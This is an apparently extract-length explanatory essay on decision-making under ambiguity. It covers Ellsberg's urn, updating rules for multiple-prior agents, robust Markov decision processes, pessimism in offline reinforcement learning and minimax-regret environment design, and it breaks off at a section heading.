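The announcement "not yellow" leaves 30 + n balls that might have been drawn. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the ball is black is now n/(30 + n), and the chance that it is red is 30/(30 + n).

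| Black balls | "Black or yellow", before | "Red or yellow", before | "Black or yellow", after "not yellow" | "Red or yellow", after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Before the news, the bets on black and yellow hedge each other, because an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. The announcement rules out yellow, which removes the hedge. The agent is left with a bet on black alone, and the urn may contain no black balls.

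### Updating every prior

The table uses prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and drops only the priors that gave the news zero probability. For example, if the ball turns out to be yellow, the agent drops the prior with 60 black balls.

An agent with a single prior can't reverse its preference in this way. Its expected utility before the news is an average of its expected utilities after each possible announcement:

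EU = P(not yellow) · EU(after "not yellow") + P(yellow) · EU(after "yellow")

The two bets are equally good after "yellow", so whichever is better after "not yellow" must also be at least as good beforehand. The equation fails for minima because the worst prior for the whole bet may differ from the worst prior after a particular announcement. MMEU agents can therefore be dynamically inconsistent, meaning they may not want to carry out the plan they first judged best.

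Prior-by-prior updating also ignores how likely the news was under each prior. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn had 60 black balls, but had only a one in three chance if it had none. The news is therefore evidence for black balls, yet the agent still values a bet on black at 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied another rule, which keeps only the priors under which the news was most likely. In this urn, that leaves the prior with 60 black balls, and the agent keeps to its first choice. But the agent is then certain of the urn's contents after learning only that one ball is not yellow, and the rule does not always prevent reversals.

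### Paying not to know

Suppose the agent must choose its bet after the announcement, unless it pays beforehand to prevent the announcement. If it hears nothing, it will bet on "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3. If it hears the news, it will bet on red after "not yellow" and win anyway after "yellow". This is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 at the start. The agent will therefore pay up to 1/3, the difference between the two values, to avoid free information.

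An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind does worse. Suppose it holds a ticket for "red or yellow" and pays 0.1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If it then hears "not yellow", it pays another 0.1 to change back, so it has its original ticket and has lost 0.2. If it hears "yellow", both tickets win, so it has lost 0.1 by trading. It would have been better off in every state if it had never traded.

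In other cases the agent's valuation falls whatever the news is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn in which the chance of black is between 0.3 and 0.7. An announcer says "match" for heads and black or tails and red, and "no match" otherwise. If the chance of black is p, the chance of heads is p after "match" and 1 − p after "no match". The chance of heads was exactly 0.5 before the announcement, but after either announcement it is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a widening that statisticians call dilation.

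A bet on heads is therefore worth 0.5 before the announcement and 0.3 after it. If the agent were also offered a ticket with a known 40 per cent chance of the same prize, it would choose the bet on heads before the announcement and the ticket afterwards, whichever announcement it heard. Keeping only the best-predicting priors would not prevent this reversal, because every prior gave "match" a chance of one half and so none would be discarded.

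### Absurd behaviour or a reasonable trade-off

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such results count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. In their view, anyone who accepts those choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same journal issue with *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009). He says that the results are well known and follow from a choice among three attractive properties: freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means that a choice depends only on the remaining uncertainty and the payoffs still available, not on what might have happened. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to the sure-thing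 principle. Ellsberg's choices violate that principle, so a theory that allows them must give up at least part of one of those two properties.

He also disputes the phrase "information aversion". Paying not to hear the news gives the agent less information, but it also lets the agent carry out its preferred plan, so the payment doesn't show that it dislikes information. A proper test would let the agent commit to any plan, with or without the news. The news then can't make it worse off, because it can commit to ignoring what it hears.

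Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information is useful. Without the announcement, the agent can now bet only on "red or yellow" or on black. With it, the agent can choose between these bets after hearing the news, so it can plan to bet on black after "not yellow" and on "red or yellow" after "yellow". This plan wins with probability 2/3 under every prior, while the best bet without the news is worth 1/3. The news would therefore be worth 1/3 to an agent that could commit to the plan. But an agent that can't commit will choose "red or yellow" even after "not yellow", which again leaves it with 1/3, so the news is worth nothing to it. Siniscalchi has another example in which the news keeps some of its value for such an agent.

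Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because his craving has a physiological cause that he can't reason away. They think a model of uncertainty is different, because people make it to help them think and can change it if they dislike the results. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should give people as much time as they want to reconsider, then accept whatever preferences remain. If someone still prefers black-or-yellow now and red later, he argues, calling this irrational only expresses the critic's taste.

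This is a good defence of people who have reflected on their choices and kept them. It is less useful to someone choosing a rule to adopt or build into an agent, because they have no settled preferences to defend and want to know the disadvantages of each rule.

### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi's own approach gives up dynamic consistency. His agent predicts what it will want after each announcement and chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. Economists call this sophisticated planning and trace it to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time.

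A sophisticated agent avoids the sequence of trades that cost the careless one 0.2. Before paying to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", it foresees that it would later pay to change back, so it keeps its ticket. In the version with a silent option, it pays for silence if the price is below 1/3.

Its weakness is that the agent may refuse a useful warning. Suppose losing the bet means ruin. In Siniscalchi's modified example, the announcement would let the agent raise its lowest chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3, but the agent knows it would not use the news that way. If it had to give up anything to hear the announcement, it would decline. This agent would value the ability to commit in advance as much as a committed agent values the news.

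### Keeping to the first plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed giving up consequentialism instead. Their agent carries out its original plan and updates its priors in a way that keeps the plan optimal. One version of their rule keeps as many priors as possible while meeting that requirement. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that planned to bet on "black or yellow" and then hears "not yellow" must ignore every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. The lowest chances of black and red are then both 1/3, so the agent has no reason to switch.

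The agent ignores those priors because they would upset its plan, not because the news counts against them in particular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of beliefs and criticise it with an example about sunk costs. Suppose the agent will win on yellow only if it pays 0.3 in advance, and that after "not yellow" it can bet on red or black. Paying and planning to bet on black is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, while the best plan without paying is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. So the agent pays, and after "not yellow" it bets on black. If the fee were 0.4, it would not pay, and after "not yellow" it would bet on red. The remaining bets are the same in both cases, apart from the money it has already spent.

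Siniscalchi thinks the sunk cost is a distraction, because the fee matters only by determining which plan was best. He objects instead that the agent's ambiguity comes to depend on a prize it can no longer win, whereas Ellsberg took ambiguity to depend on information. Suppose the urn has 30 red balls and at most 31 black ones, and the agent hears "not yellow". If yellow would have paid 1, its best plan was to bet on black, and to keep to that plan it must discard every prior except those with 30 or 31 black balls. If yellow would have paid nothing, its best plan was to bet on red, and it can keep every prior. After the same announcement about the same urn, the agent therefore treats the contents as almost known in the first case and as very uncertain in the second.

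This is a serious objection if the set of priors is supposed to describe what the agent knows. It matters less if the agent has resolved to follow a plan and doesn't adjust its beliefs to justify doing so. The agent can still think that there may be no black balls, and bet on black because that was part of the plan with the best guarantee. The infra-Bayesian update, designed for learning agents, also preserves plans by keeping track of payoffs in cases that the news has ruled out.

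### Enlarging the set of priors

The remaining remedy is to restrict which sets of priors an agent may have. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) proved that for an MMEU agent to be dynamically consistent while its choices depend only on what can happen next, its set of priors must be rectangular and it must update the set prior by prior.

A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' views about the news with its members' views about what follows. For the urn, this means that if m, p and q are any three priors in the set, it must also contain the prior P given by

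P(A) = m(not yellow) · p(A | not yellow) + m(yellow) · q(A | yellow)

for every event A. If m, p and q are the same prior, P is that prior too. The requirement has force because they may differ.

The original set of priors for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. Under the prior with 60 black balls, "not yellow" is certain. Under the prior with no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Combining the first prior's chance of "not yellow" with the second's chance of red given "not yellow" gives a prior under which red is certain. Once the set includes this prior, the lowest chance of winning on "black or yellow" is 0 from the start. A bet on "red or yellow" loses only on black, and the highest chance of black in the enlarged set is 1 × 2/3, so the bet's lowest chance of winning is still 1/3.

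The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement. It no longer reverses its preference, but it also no longer makes the choice that MMEU was meant to explain. The same thing happens with the narrower range that Epstein and Schneider use, which is equivalent to between 15 and 45 black balls. In the original set, the minimum probabilities of "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" are 2/3 and 1/2. In the smallest rectangular set containing it, they are 4/9 and 1/2. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

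The enlarged set is also hard to read as a description of the urn. The agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red, but if there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, its priors now put the chance of red between 1/9 and 1. Epstein and Schneider answer that the priors representing an agent's preferences need not match the probabilities it thinks possible, because those priors also reflect reasoning backwards from later choices. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until its advice no longer leads to sure regret. For this urn, one of the added experts would have to be certain that the ball is red, which everyone on the original panel knows is false.

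Whether a set is rectangular depends on what news the agent expects. If the announcer says whether the ball is red instead of whether it is yellow, the original set is already rectangular, and the agent can prefer "black or yellow" at the start without a later conflict. Epstein and Schneider take the sequence of news as fixed. If an agent could choose the news, and enlarged its set only when it expected to hear whether the ball is yellow, it would value its choice at 2/3 without the announcement and 1/3 with it, so it would still pay to avoid the announcement.

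Rectangular sets are more natural when the uncertainty arises one step at a time. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a process that moves up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the chance of moving up is within a range, say 0.4 to 0.6. If the chance can change at every step, every combination of chances in that range describes a possible process, and the probability that the first two moves go in different directions is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the chance is unknown but constant, that probability is between 0.48 and 0.5, and a rectangular set adds possibilities that the agent could have excluded. Planning algorithms that work backwards use the same condition, with the same advantage and drawback.

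### Which remedy protects best

If the agent can't avoid the announcement, we can compare the remedies by the lowest chance of winning each gives under any of the original priors.

| Agent | Preferred bet at the start | Bet after "not yellow" | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Black or yellow | Red | 1/3 |
| Committed to its first plan | Black or yellow | Black | 2/3 |
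| Using the rectangular set | Red or yellow | Red | 1/3 |

If losing means ruin, committing to a plan gives the best guarantee as judged before the news, but the plan can look terrible afterwards. If the urn has no black balls, an agent that hears "not yellow" and bets on black will certainly be ruined, when switching to red would have saved it. The guarantee of 2/3 already accounts for this, because an urn with no black balls is also the one most likely to yield a yellow ball. But the agent has to accept that reasoning even after learning that the ball isn't yellow, and its plan has to cover whatever news arrives.

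### Ambiguity aversion as a bias

An agent with one prior needs none of these remedies. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues on other grounds that people should try to be more like such an agent. In his example, a friend who follows MMEU is offered bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One ticket pays $1.10 on heads, another pays $1.10 on tails, and each costs 50 cents. In the worst case, either ticket has an expected profit of 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50, or minus 6 cents, so the friend refuses to buy just one. He would buy both, because together they guarantee a profit of 10 cents. Soares objects that opportunities often come one at a time and then pass, and that someone who treats the coin as fair expects to gain 5 cents from either ticket.

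In *Knightian Uncertainty: Bayesian Agents and the MMEU Rule*, Soares argues that MMEU is no counterexample to the Bayesian framework, but he doesn't claim that ambiguity aversion is always incoherent. He imagines two expected utility maximisers who behave as his friend does. One of them, Paranoid Perry, acts as though an adversary decides whatever he doesn't know. If Perry thinks an adversary filled Ellsberg's urn with more black balls than red to defeat a bet on "red or yellow", he prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" before the announcement, and black to red after hearing "not yellow". He makes Ellsberg's choice and doesn't reverse it, because he updates a single belief. To prefer red to black in Ellsberg's other pair of bets, he has to suppose that the adversary filled the urn differently for that pair.

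*Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule*, the last post in the series, turns from what agents could coherently want to how people should decide. Soares attributes much of people's apparent ambiguity aversion to suspicion, risk aversion and loss aversion. Suspicion can be sensible, since a bookmaker who offers even odds on a match may know which player is better, but a Bayesian can account for that. Soares regards the other two as known biases, and concludes that MMEU may help describe people's behavior but probably isn't a rule they should follow.

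Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a similar explanation, suggesting that people in Ellsberg's experiments mistakenly expect the experimenter to work against them. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects, of different ages and in different countries, make this mistake, and points out that some experiments have tried to control for it.

Soares's explanation can account for much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that all of it is a bias. Someone who trusts the experimenter, understands the odds and still prefers the known urn isn't acting out of suspicion, and calling him biased assumes that he ought to act on a best guess. The coin bets are also a poor guide to decisions that risk ruin. Refusing a single ticket costs an expected 5 cents, and gains and losses tend to even out over many such bets. As Knight recognised, that doesn't help someone whose whole fortune or life is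 at stake.

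## A planner that does not know its transition probabilities

Unlike the agent with Ellsberg's urn, who heard one announcement and settled one bet, a robot or a program that routes aircraft makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it will face later. Planning researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. As with absorbing states, "state" here means the agent's own situation, such as its position and fuel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

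A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s onwards. To solve the equation, the planner starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

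Engineers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from records, and small errors can change which policy looks best. The robust version of the problem therefore replaces each distribution with an uncertainty set P(s, a), containing every distribution the planner wants to guard against:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005) proved that solving this equation gives the policy with the best worst case. This criterion is MMEU applied to whole policies, where each policy has a set of possible distributions over the agent's paths. Iyengar credits Gilboa and Schmeidler, and Epstein and Schneider, for the underlying theory. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly still converges, and the agent can follow the best policy without randomizing or remembering earlier steps.

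### A safe action and a bold one

Suppose a machine can take a safe action that pays 1 at every step for ever, or a bold action that pays 2 but ruins the machine with probability q. A ruined machine earns nothing. With γ at 0.9, the safe action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking the bold action at every step is worth

V = 2 + 0.9(1 − q)V, which gives V = 2/(0.1 + 0.9q)

This is about 13.8 if q is 0.05 and about 7.1 if q is 0.2. The two actions are equally good at q = 1/9, or about 0.11.

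A robust planner that puts q between 0.05 and 0.2 plays safe, because the bold action's worst case is 7.1. That worst case depends only on the top of the interval, so lowering the bottom from 0.05 to 0 has no effect. Lowering the top from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the worst case to 10.5, and the planner then takes the bold action. If q is really 0.05, a planner that plays safe forgoes 3.8 of a possible 13.8, more than a quarter.

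The planner with the lower interval will almost certainly ruin the machine. Even if q is only 0.05, the machine has about an 8 per cent chance of still running after 50 bold steps. The robust equation protects the planner against underestimating the chance of ruin, but it still weighs ruin against reward.

The break-even chance of ruin depends on the discount factor γ and the value given to ruin. If ruin is worth 0, the break-even chance is (1 − γ)/γ. This is about 1 per cent when γ is 0.99, and when γ is 0.5 it reaches 100 per cent, so even certain ruin is no worse than playing safe. If ruin is worth −100 and γ is 0.9, the break-even chance is 1 in 99.

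A planner with a fixed number of steps left may gamble near the end. With q as high as 0.2, a planner using the robust equation chooses the safe action when at least six steps remain and the bold one when five or fewer remain, because little future reward is left to lose. This is sensible if the machine will be scrapped when the steps run out. If the programmer set the horizon only for convenience, the planner ignores most of the reward that would be lost to ruin.

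### Choosing the worst case step by step

The robust equation can be solved one step at a time if the uncertainty sets are rectangular, the same condition that an MMEU agent needed for dynamic consistency. In an MDP, rectangularity means that the worst distribution for one action in one state doesn't restrict the worst distribution for any other action or state, or at any other time. The worst case for a whole policy then consists of the worst cases for its steps, so the planner can work backwards. Iyengar calls rectangularity a form of independence and warns that it isn't always appropriate.

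Rectangularity can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a vehicle must cross a river and then a desert. In the wet season it has a 10 per cent chance of being lost in the river and a 1 per cent chance of being lost in the desert, and in the dry season these are reversed. The planner doesn't know the season. In either season the vehicle gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. But a rectangular set also allows the wet-season river risk to be combined with the dry-season desert risk, so the planner computes a worst case of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If a ferry offers an 85 per cent chance of getting through in both seasons, the planner takes the ferry, although the overland route is better in both.

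The condition can also hide the value of learning. Grand-Clément gives an example that we can picture as a room with two levers. One lever always leads to a good room that pays 1, and the other to a bad room that pays nothing. The agent returns to the levers after each visit, but doesn't know which lever is which.

| What the worst case may vary | Best policy | Guaranteed value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
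| Which lever works, fixed for ever | Toss a coin once, then use what it learned | 4.29 |
| Which lever works, on each visit | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| Each lever separately, so both may fail | Anything | 0 |

If the working lever is fixed, one pull reveals it. The best policy therefore has to remember the result, and no policy that treats every visit alike can guarantee more than 2.37. In the middle row, the set is rectangular across states but keeps the link between the two levers, a property called s-rectangularity. The last row, which matches Iyengar's sets, drops that link, so the planner has to allow for both levers being useless even though it knows that one works. Every policy then guarantees 0, and the planner has no reason to prefer one over another.

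Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues in which a traveller with no decisions to make moves between n towns and earns 1 on each visit home. The uncertainty set contains every way of assigning probabilities to the permitted roads such that the probabilities of leaving each town add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of arriving there. The value can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that figure only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Finding the worst case would therefore settle whether such a trip exists, a well-known problem for which nobody has an efficient general method.

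Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes the usual rectangular sets as "quite conservative" because they ignore relations between the transition probabilities of different states. It proposes sets in which all the probabilities depend on a few underlying factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a step-by-step equation still holds for sets of this kind if each factor varies independently. Grand-Clément's notes also cover sets nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", which limit how many of the probabilities may depart from their estimates. These sets remove some impossible combinations, but the designer has to know which relations hold and, in the vehicle's case, tell the planner that a flood and a drought don't occur together.

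### Routing aircraft around storms

One of the first applications, *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, aimed to reduce air traffic delays caused by storms in the United States. Storm forecasts were poor, with a false-alarm rate of 0.75 and a detection probability of 0.28, but dispatchers treated a predicted storm zone as a solid obstacle and sent aircraft around it.

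In a simulation by Nilim and colleagues, an aircraft has 360 nautical miles to fly, which takes 45 minutes in a straight line, and a possible storm lies across its path. The planner receives a weather report every 15 minutes. A storm lasts until the next report with probability 0.8, and a clear zone turns stormy with probability 0.25. The planner can therefore head towards the zone and turn away later if it has to. The simulation compared three ways of choosing the route.

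| Method | Delay, as a share of the direct flight |
|---|---|
| Avoid the zone completely | 51.5% |
| Ordinary planner, exact probabilities | 8.02% |
| Ordinary planner, wrong probabilities | At least 25.1% |
| Robust planner, wrong probabilities | Almost 10% less than the ordinary planner |

The last figure is probably a difference in percentage points, since the paper uses "less delay" that way elsewhere. The robust planner took 8.32 seconds to compute its route, and the ordinary one took 3.83. When the uncertainty set contained only the estimated probabilities, the two planners chose the same route.

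The old practice is closest to Wald's rule because it assumes the storm will be there. The robust planner did much better by considering only probabilities reasonably close to the estimates, so most of the saving came from not planning for the worst conceivable weather.

These results provide little evidence about ruin. The pilot always knows whether there is a storm within 15 minutes' flight, and the planner heavily penalizes entering one, so a wrong probability leads to a longer detour, not a crash. The test was also a computer simulation with only one aircraft and one storm zone. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report a path-planning example with a similar result. The robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time, even when they made only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

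### How large the set should be

The designer could give every transition probability its own interval. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, advise against this, because such intervals can represent statistical error very poorly and produce very conservative policies. They and Iyengar instead measure how far a whole distribution p is from the estimate p̂, using relative entropy:

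D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) · log[p(s′)/p̂(s′)]

D(p‖p̂) is zero when p and p̂ are equal and grows as they diverge. Iyengar's set contains every p for which D(p‖p̂) is at most c/(2n), where n is the number of times the records show that action in that state. The constant c comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on the designer's chosen confidence level and the number of possible next states. With two possible next states and 95 per cent confidence, c is 3.84.

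Suppose engineers have records of machines taking the bold action, and one machine in twenty was ruined. The estimate of q is 0.05 regardless of the number of records, but the top of the interval depends on that number.

| Bold actions on record | Ruined | Highest q in the set | Worst-case value | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.170 | 7.9 | Safe |
| 40 | 2 | 0.130 | 9.2 | Safe |
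| 100 | 5 | 0.098 | 10.6 | Bold |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.064 | 12.7 | Bold |

With 100 records, requiring 99 per cent confidence instead of 95 raises the highest q to 0.115, and the planner goes back to the safe action. No amount of data determines which confidence level the designer should use. The constant c has the same role here as the size of the set of priors in MMEU, though the designer can at least say what c means.

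To get a guarantee for the whole plan, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in an article also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build one region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, and then find the policy with the best worst case over it. The policy's guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Separate sets at 95 per cent confidence do not ensure 95 per cent confidence in the whole plan. With 100 independent state-action pairs, the chance that all 100 sets contain the truth is below 1 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the designer needs about 99.95 per cent confidence for each set. The highest q after 100 bold actions is then about 0.142, so the planner plays safe because of the number of state-action pairs, not because of the bold action itself.

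The order of p and p̂ in the formula also greatly affects how the planner treats ruin. Suppose the records contain 100 bold actions and no ruined machines. The probability of ruin under p̂ is then zero, and D(p‖p̂) is infinite for any p under which ruin is possible. Iyengar's set therefore contains only q = 0, and the robust planner treats the bold action as harmless. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood set uses D(p̂‖p) instead, which measures how well p fits the records. At the same threshold, this set includes values of q up to 1.9 per cent. If ruin is worth −100, the planner takes the bold action with the first set and refuses it with the second.

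A designer who prefers the first set can give ruin a small positive probability in the reference distribution. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets based on a prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the records. Both remedies rely on someone's judgement about a disaster that hasn't happened, although worst-case planning was supposed to avoid the need for that judgement.

Statisticians can combine old observations because they assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed, but the robust equation allows them to change at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui used the changing version as an approximation because the fixed one seemed hard to solve. They proved that the two versions have the same worst-case value in an infinite-horizon discounted problem with a separate set of possible probabilities for each action in each state, because changing the worst fixed probabilities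 later cannot make the value any worse.

The extra computation is modest. For each action, the planner has to find which distribution in the set gives the lowest expected value. Both papers reduce this to a search over a single number, regardless of the number of next states.

### Learning from a fixed log

The methods so far assume that someone can list the states and count what happened in each. Offline reinforcement learning deals with larger problems. A program learns a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything new while learning. A hospital might use this for treatment decisions, since it has years of records but can't let a program experiment on patients.

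The main difficulty is that a program that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 1, and the log contains four noisy trials of each, so each average is typically off by 0.5. The highest average will be around 2.25. A program that could try that action would soon discover the mistake, but an offline program has only the log. The problem is worse in long plans, because overestimating later states makes the actions leading to them look better than they are.

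The usual remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, meaning the estimate minus a penalty for thin evidence. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets out a simple version. The program works backwards from the last step, as in the Bellman equation, and subtracts

Γ(s, a) = C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n(s, a)

from the estimated value of each action. Here n(s, a) is the number of times the log shows action a in state s, H is the number of steps in the plan, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the chance of failure the designer will accept, and C is a constant. Four times as much data halves the penalty. If the penalty were just 1/√n, an action with an average of 1 over 400 trials would score 0.95, and one with an average of 1.4 over four trials would score 0.9. The program would choose the first. The penalty does roughly the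 same job as the inner minimum in the robust equation, without requiring the program to search a set of distributions.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave this approach a general justification. They require a penalty that is larger than the estimation error with high probability, which they call an uncertainty quantifier. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single decision. Let a be the action the program chooses and b the action that is really best, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Then

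true value of a ≥ estimate of a − Γ(a) ≥ estimate of b − Γ(b) ≥ true value of b − 2Γ(b)

The middle step holds because the program chose the action with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action. Poor coverage of the bad actions doesn't weaken this bound, as long as the log covers the best action well. Without the penalties, the program could choose a bad action because its few logged outcomes happened to be good.

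For MDPs with a certain linear structure, Jin, Yang and Wang proved that the loss is close to the smallest any method can guarantee from the same data, up to factors that depend on the dimension of the problem and the length of the plan. The proof does not assume that the log covers every state and action. The result is strong for expected reward but less useful for avoiding ruin, because if the log never shows the best action, that action's penalty is large and the guarantee allows a large loss.

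*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It learns a model of the transitions from the log and classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. It then plans in an altered model where every unknown pair leads to HALT, an absorbing state with a negative reward, so in effect it treats unknown actions as ruinous. Suppose HALT gives a reward of −5 at each step and γ is 0.9, so that reaching it has a value of −50. An unknown action with an immediate reward of 2 then has a value of 2 − 0.9 × 50 = −43, and the program avoids it if another action has a higher value.

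The theory defines "unknown" by the error of the learned model, which the program can't observe. In practice, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the program trains several models on the same log and compares their predictions. If any two disagree by more than a threshold, it treats the action as unknown.

Kidambi and colleagues proved a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, and showed that no offline method can improve on it in the worst case. With plenty of data, the limit depends mainly on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory, according to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020). The program loses little by staying in known territory if the best policy also stays there, but it may never find a best policy that needs one unfamiliar step early on.

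MOReL also achieved leading results at the time on standard simulated control tasks. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the MOReL paper with its released code and found no absorbing HALT state in the code. The code also used a significantly different penalty and calculated the threshold differently. Some form of pessimism probably helped, but the benchmark scores don't establish that the absorbing state did.

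The construction is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when the program enters unreliable territory, which is equivalent to moving the program to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This is cautious only if carrying on is worth more than 0. If each step of ordinary work has a reward of −1 and carrying on forever is worth −10, a planner would enter unreliable territory to end the run. Giving the absorbing state a large negative reward prevents this, but the designer then has to decide how bad the unknown is.

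MOPO, a method from the same year as MOReL, instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens it to a lower confidence bound. A large enough estimated reward can outweigh the penalty, so MOReL's cut-off is the better choice if unfamiliar actions may be ruinous. But the cut-off gives the program little basis for choosing when every action in its current state is unknown, because all of them lead to HALT and only the immediate reward can separate them. The regulator had much the same problem under Wald's rule when every act could end in disaster. An agent with access to a mentor can ask for help in such a state.

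Neither method deals well with rare accidents in situations that appear often in the log. Suppose the real chance of a crash on a certain turn is 1 in 500. A log of 200 such turns would contain no crash about two times in three. Models trained on a crash-free log would probably all predict that the turn is harmless, and since their predictions match, MOReL would classify the turn as known. A lower confidence bound is a little safer, because it still subtracts a penalty from the turn's estimated value after 200 trials. But that penalty depends on the number of trials and the length of the plan, and it will be far too small unless the designer also scales it to how harmful a crash would be.

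## Training on the environments where the agent falls furthest short

An offline program can learn only from its log. When a program learns in a simulator, its designer can generate almost unlimited practice situations and has to choose which ones to use. For example, the designer of a robot that navigates buildings may know that the walls and the destination could be anywhere, but not which layouts the robot will encounter.

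*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed leaving part of this choice to a second program. The designer supplies a simulator with free settings, such as the positions of the walls, and the second program picks the settings while the agent trains. Researchers call each complete choice of settings a level.

In decision theory's terms, the levels are the states and the agent's policy is the act, so each way of picking levels corresponds to one of the rules the regulator compared. Picking levels at random, known as domain randomisation, corresponds to Laplace's rule. Having an adversary program pick the levels where the agent scores lowest corresponds to Wald's. Dennis and colleagues proposed an adversary based on Savage's minimax regret.

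### Why the worst levels teach nothing

An adversary can lower the agent's score most easily by walling off the destination, so that every policy scores zero. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the agent learns nothing from a level where no behaviour earns a reward. Wald's rule again produces a tie, because a single unsolvable level gives every policy the same worst case.

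Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary of this kind on simple mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In most of their runs, about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with at most about 18 per cent of the random mazes it drew from. The agents trained with this adversary did badly even on ordinary mazes.

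Regret removes the incentive to build such levels, as these illustrative scores show.

| Level | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Walled-off destination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's score picks the walled-off destination, while one that maximises regret picks the corridor. Once the agent learns the corridor, its regret there falls and the adversary has to look for another weakness.

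Dennis and colleagues also proved a guarantee for tasks where every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the two is larger than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then every minimax regret policy does too. This is because a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a regret smaller than the gap, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still cites this guarantee to support training on regret.

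### PAIRED

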